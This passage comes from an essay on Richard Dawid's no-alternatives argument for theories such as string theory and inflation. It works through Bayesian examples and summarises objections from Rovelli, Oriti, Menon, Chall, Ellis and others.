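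$$P(A\mid F)-P(A)=\frac{y_1\,y_2\,(t_1-t_2)(f_1-f_2)}{P(F)}$$

or 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.55, which is 0.09. It would be zero if we already knew whether there were few alternatives, or if the number made no difference to the theory's prospects or to the search. When there are more than two possible numbers, the proof adds up a similar term for each pair of them. None of these terms is negative, and the fifth assumption makes at least one positive.

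But the theory's probability cannot rise above 50% in this example, because it would be only 50% even if we were certain that the theory had few alternatives. Dawid's other arguments do not remove this limit, since they too support a theory by suggesting that it has few alternatives. For example, if the theory also explains something unexpected, and such an explanation is three times as likely when there are few alternatives, the theory's probability rises from 39% to about 46%.

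Dawid and colleagues point out that a failed search also supports the hypothesis that the problem is very hard. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be manageable or so hard that any search would fail, and that the chances of failure for a manageable problem are 0.8 and 0.3, as before. The failed search raises the theory's probability only from 30% to 33%, while the probability that the problem is too hard rises from 50% to about 65%.

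Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the theorem does not guarantee more than a negligible increase in a theory's probability. In the example, if we give only 1% to there being few alternatives, the theory starts at 10.4%, and the failed search raises it to 11.0%. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that in a successful field it is plausible to assume the priors that make the increase significant. Dawid and colleagues had already suggested basing these priors on the record of similar theories. If that record raised the probability of few alternatives from 50% to 80%, the theory would start at 42%, and the failed search would raise it to 47%. The record would contribute 12 percentage points and the search only 5, so the result depends heavily on whether the earlier theories really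 were similar.

### Theories that share all their predictions

Empirical adequacy concerns only what a theory predicts. Dawid and colleagues therefore count two theories as one if they make exactly the same predictions, and give de Broglie–Bohm theory and the standard Copenhagen version of quantum mechanics as an example. They need this rule because, if they asked whether a theory was *true*, anyone could invent infinitely many rivals that no observation could distinguish from it, which would threaten the argument.

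The theorem can therefore support predictions that nobody has tested yet, such as those string theory will make about very high energies once physicists understand it better. It cannot support one theory over another that makes all the same predictions. If T and T′ are two such theories, each with a prior of 15%, the failed search in the example raises each to 19.5% and their combined probability from 30% to 39%. Likewise, discovering that physics has no rivals would equally support ordinary physics and a perfect simulation of it.

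Dawid intends this restriction. He calls a theory viable in a given range of experiments if it agrees with all the data anyone could collect there, and he applies his method only to theories that should eventually make testable predictions. One of his reasons is that a method for assessing truth rather than viability might confirm theories that predict nothing.

### The objections of physicists

Ellis and Silk directed their demand for experimental tests partly at Dawid. Carroll, whom they also criticised, replies that nobody thinks elegance is enough, and that falsifiability was never the right way to separate science from non-science. Van Dongen, a historian of physics, supports the point about falsifiability with the case of Copernicus, who published his theory in 1543. Nobody had a meaningful way to falsify it until Galileo observed the phases of Venus in 1610, but it would be awkward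 to call the theory unscientific in the meantime. Van Dongen also notes that physicists disagree about what is testable. Ellis has described dark matter and inflation as well established, while others regard both as ways of escaping refutation.

These are good reasons not to use testability to separate science from non-science, but they do not show that Dawid's arguments are strong. Van Dongen also doubts that they are. He finds general relativity an awkward precedent for string theory, because Einstein checked his ideas against the orbit of Mercury as he developed them, and rival theories existed at the time.

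Part of the disagreement is about the word "confirmation". Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, explains that in Bayesian usage any evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability confirms it, however slightly. Most scientists call a theory "confirmed" only when they consider it reliable, and Rovelli thinks some string theorists were happy to let people confuse the two meanings. Dawid replies that he has never used the word to mean conclusive support and knows of no case in which non-empirical arguments provided it.

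Rovelli also argues that any theory lacks alternatives under suitable assumptions. He works on loop quantum gravity, a rival to string theory, and reports that its supporters also call it the "only game in town". Unlike string theorists, they do not expect a theory of gravity to unify all the forces. The theorem allows for this objection, because Y counts only alternatives that meet certain requirements. If we are 50% confident that those requirements are correct, even a proof that string theory is the only theory that meets them could not raise our confidence in string theory above 50%.

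Rovelli adds that string theory's predictions have failed. Its supporters expected a negative cosmological constant, departures from Newton's law of gravity at distances below a millimetre, and new supersymmetric particles at the Large Hadron Collider. He says that the missing particles lower the theory's probability dramatically. How much they should lower it depends on how firmly the theory predicted them. Suppose the collider had a 50% chance of finding them if string theory is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong. Failing to find them would multiply the odds on the theory by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, so someone who began at even odds would fall to 36%. Joseph Polchinski, a leading string theorist, put the theory's probability at 98.5%. Someone who held that view before the search would fall only to 97.3%.

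Oriti (2017), in *No alternative to proliferation*, doubts that the premise of the no-alternatives argument is ever true, since every field has several ideas at different stages of development. When physicists say that a theory has no alternative, they usually mean that they have judged the others less promising or less complete. The claim then only restates that judgment and gives the theory no further support. Worse, making the claim may discourage people from working on rival theories and so make the consensus look stronger than it is. Oriti recommends developing as many competing theories as possible, especially when experiments are scarce.

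The two-state example can include his worry. If most physicists have stopped looking for rivals, the search will probably fail even when there are many to find. If the chance of failure in that case rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the failed search raises the theory's probability only from 30% to 31%. Dawid (2020), in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, says that his approach gives physicists a reason to pursue alternative programmes rather than suppress them. This is consistent with the theorem, since a failed search is stronger evidence if the searchers were likely to find a rival when there were many. But we then need to know how hard people have looked, which we can't learn by counting the leading theory's supporters.

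The philosopher Cristin Chall separately objects that using the record counts the same evidence twice, because any successor to an established theory has to reproduce its predecessor's successes. Dawid replies, in Wolf's summary, that the regular success of a whole research programme is a further fact that neither theory predicts. This answers the objection in principle, although in practice it may be hard to say how much of the record is new information.

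### The case of inflation

Inflation is a good test for Dawid's arguments because some data already support it. Dawid and McCoy think that non-empirical support can make up for what the data lack, but leave physicists to decide whether it does. Wolf applies the three arguments and finds only one convincing.

Inflation does well at explaining things it was not designed to explain. Guth was studying how certain theories of particle physics would behave in the early universe when he realised that the expansion they led to would explain why space is so flat and uniform. Physicists soon found that it would also explain where galaxies came from, and they worked out the statistical pattern of the early dense regions long before anyone had measured it. Dawid and McCoy add the cosmological constant, since eternal inflation could supply the many universes that Weinberg's argument needs. This explanation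 is less secure because it depends on how typical our value of the constant is and on how we weight observers when there are infinitely many.

Wolf thinks it is too early to say that inflation has no alternatives while physicists are still working on bouncing models, although he agrees that most physicists reasonably prefer inflation. He is most critical of the argument from similar theories. Without the Higgs mechanism, the standard model of particle physics would have been inconsistent with what physicists observed, and gravitational waves follow directly from general relativity. Inflation neither follows from established physics nor is needed to make it consistent. The ordinary Big Bang model fits the observations if we assume the right starting conditions, and inflation's advantage is that it explains those conditions. Wolf thinks this is an excellent reason to work on inflation but not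 a reason to believe it.

Someone who accepts inference to the best explanation will find that distinction too sharp. If inflation makes a flat, uniform universe likely, and the ordinary model allows for one only as a special case, a Bayesian would count observing such a universe in inflation's favour. Wolf replies that nobody has a well-defined probability for the starting conditions, so we can't say how unlikely the special case is. That limits how precisely we can state inflation's advantage, but someone with a reasonable prior over the starting conditions could still give inflation some credit. Wolf thinks the case for inflation would become much stronger if astronomers detected gravitational waves from the early universe with properties that only inflation could produce.

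Even if inflation were well supported, Dawid is unsure about the further step from inflation to other universes. We can check how well his method works for string theory or the Higgs mechanism by waiting to see whether the theories pass their tests. By definition, nobody can do this for hypotheses that are untestable in principle. Dawid says he has no clear view on whether the method therefore does not apply to them or whether a good record within our own universe is enough. Ellis replied "Precisely so" to Dawid's statement of the problem.

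The claim that every good theory of the early universe implies other universes can be checked, because one good theory that does not imply them would refute it. Models in which inflation ends everywhere are already candidates. To make a no-alternatives argument for other universes, a cosmologist would have to show that these models fail a test or have some theoretical defect. A cosmologist who objects only that they seem contrived is relying on a low prior for T′.
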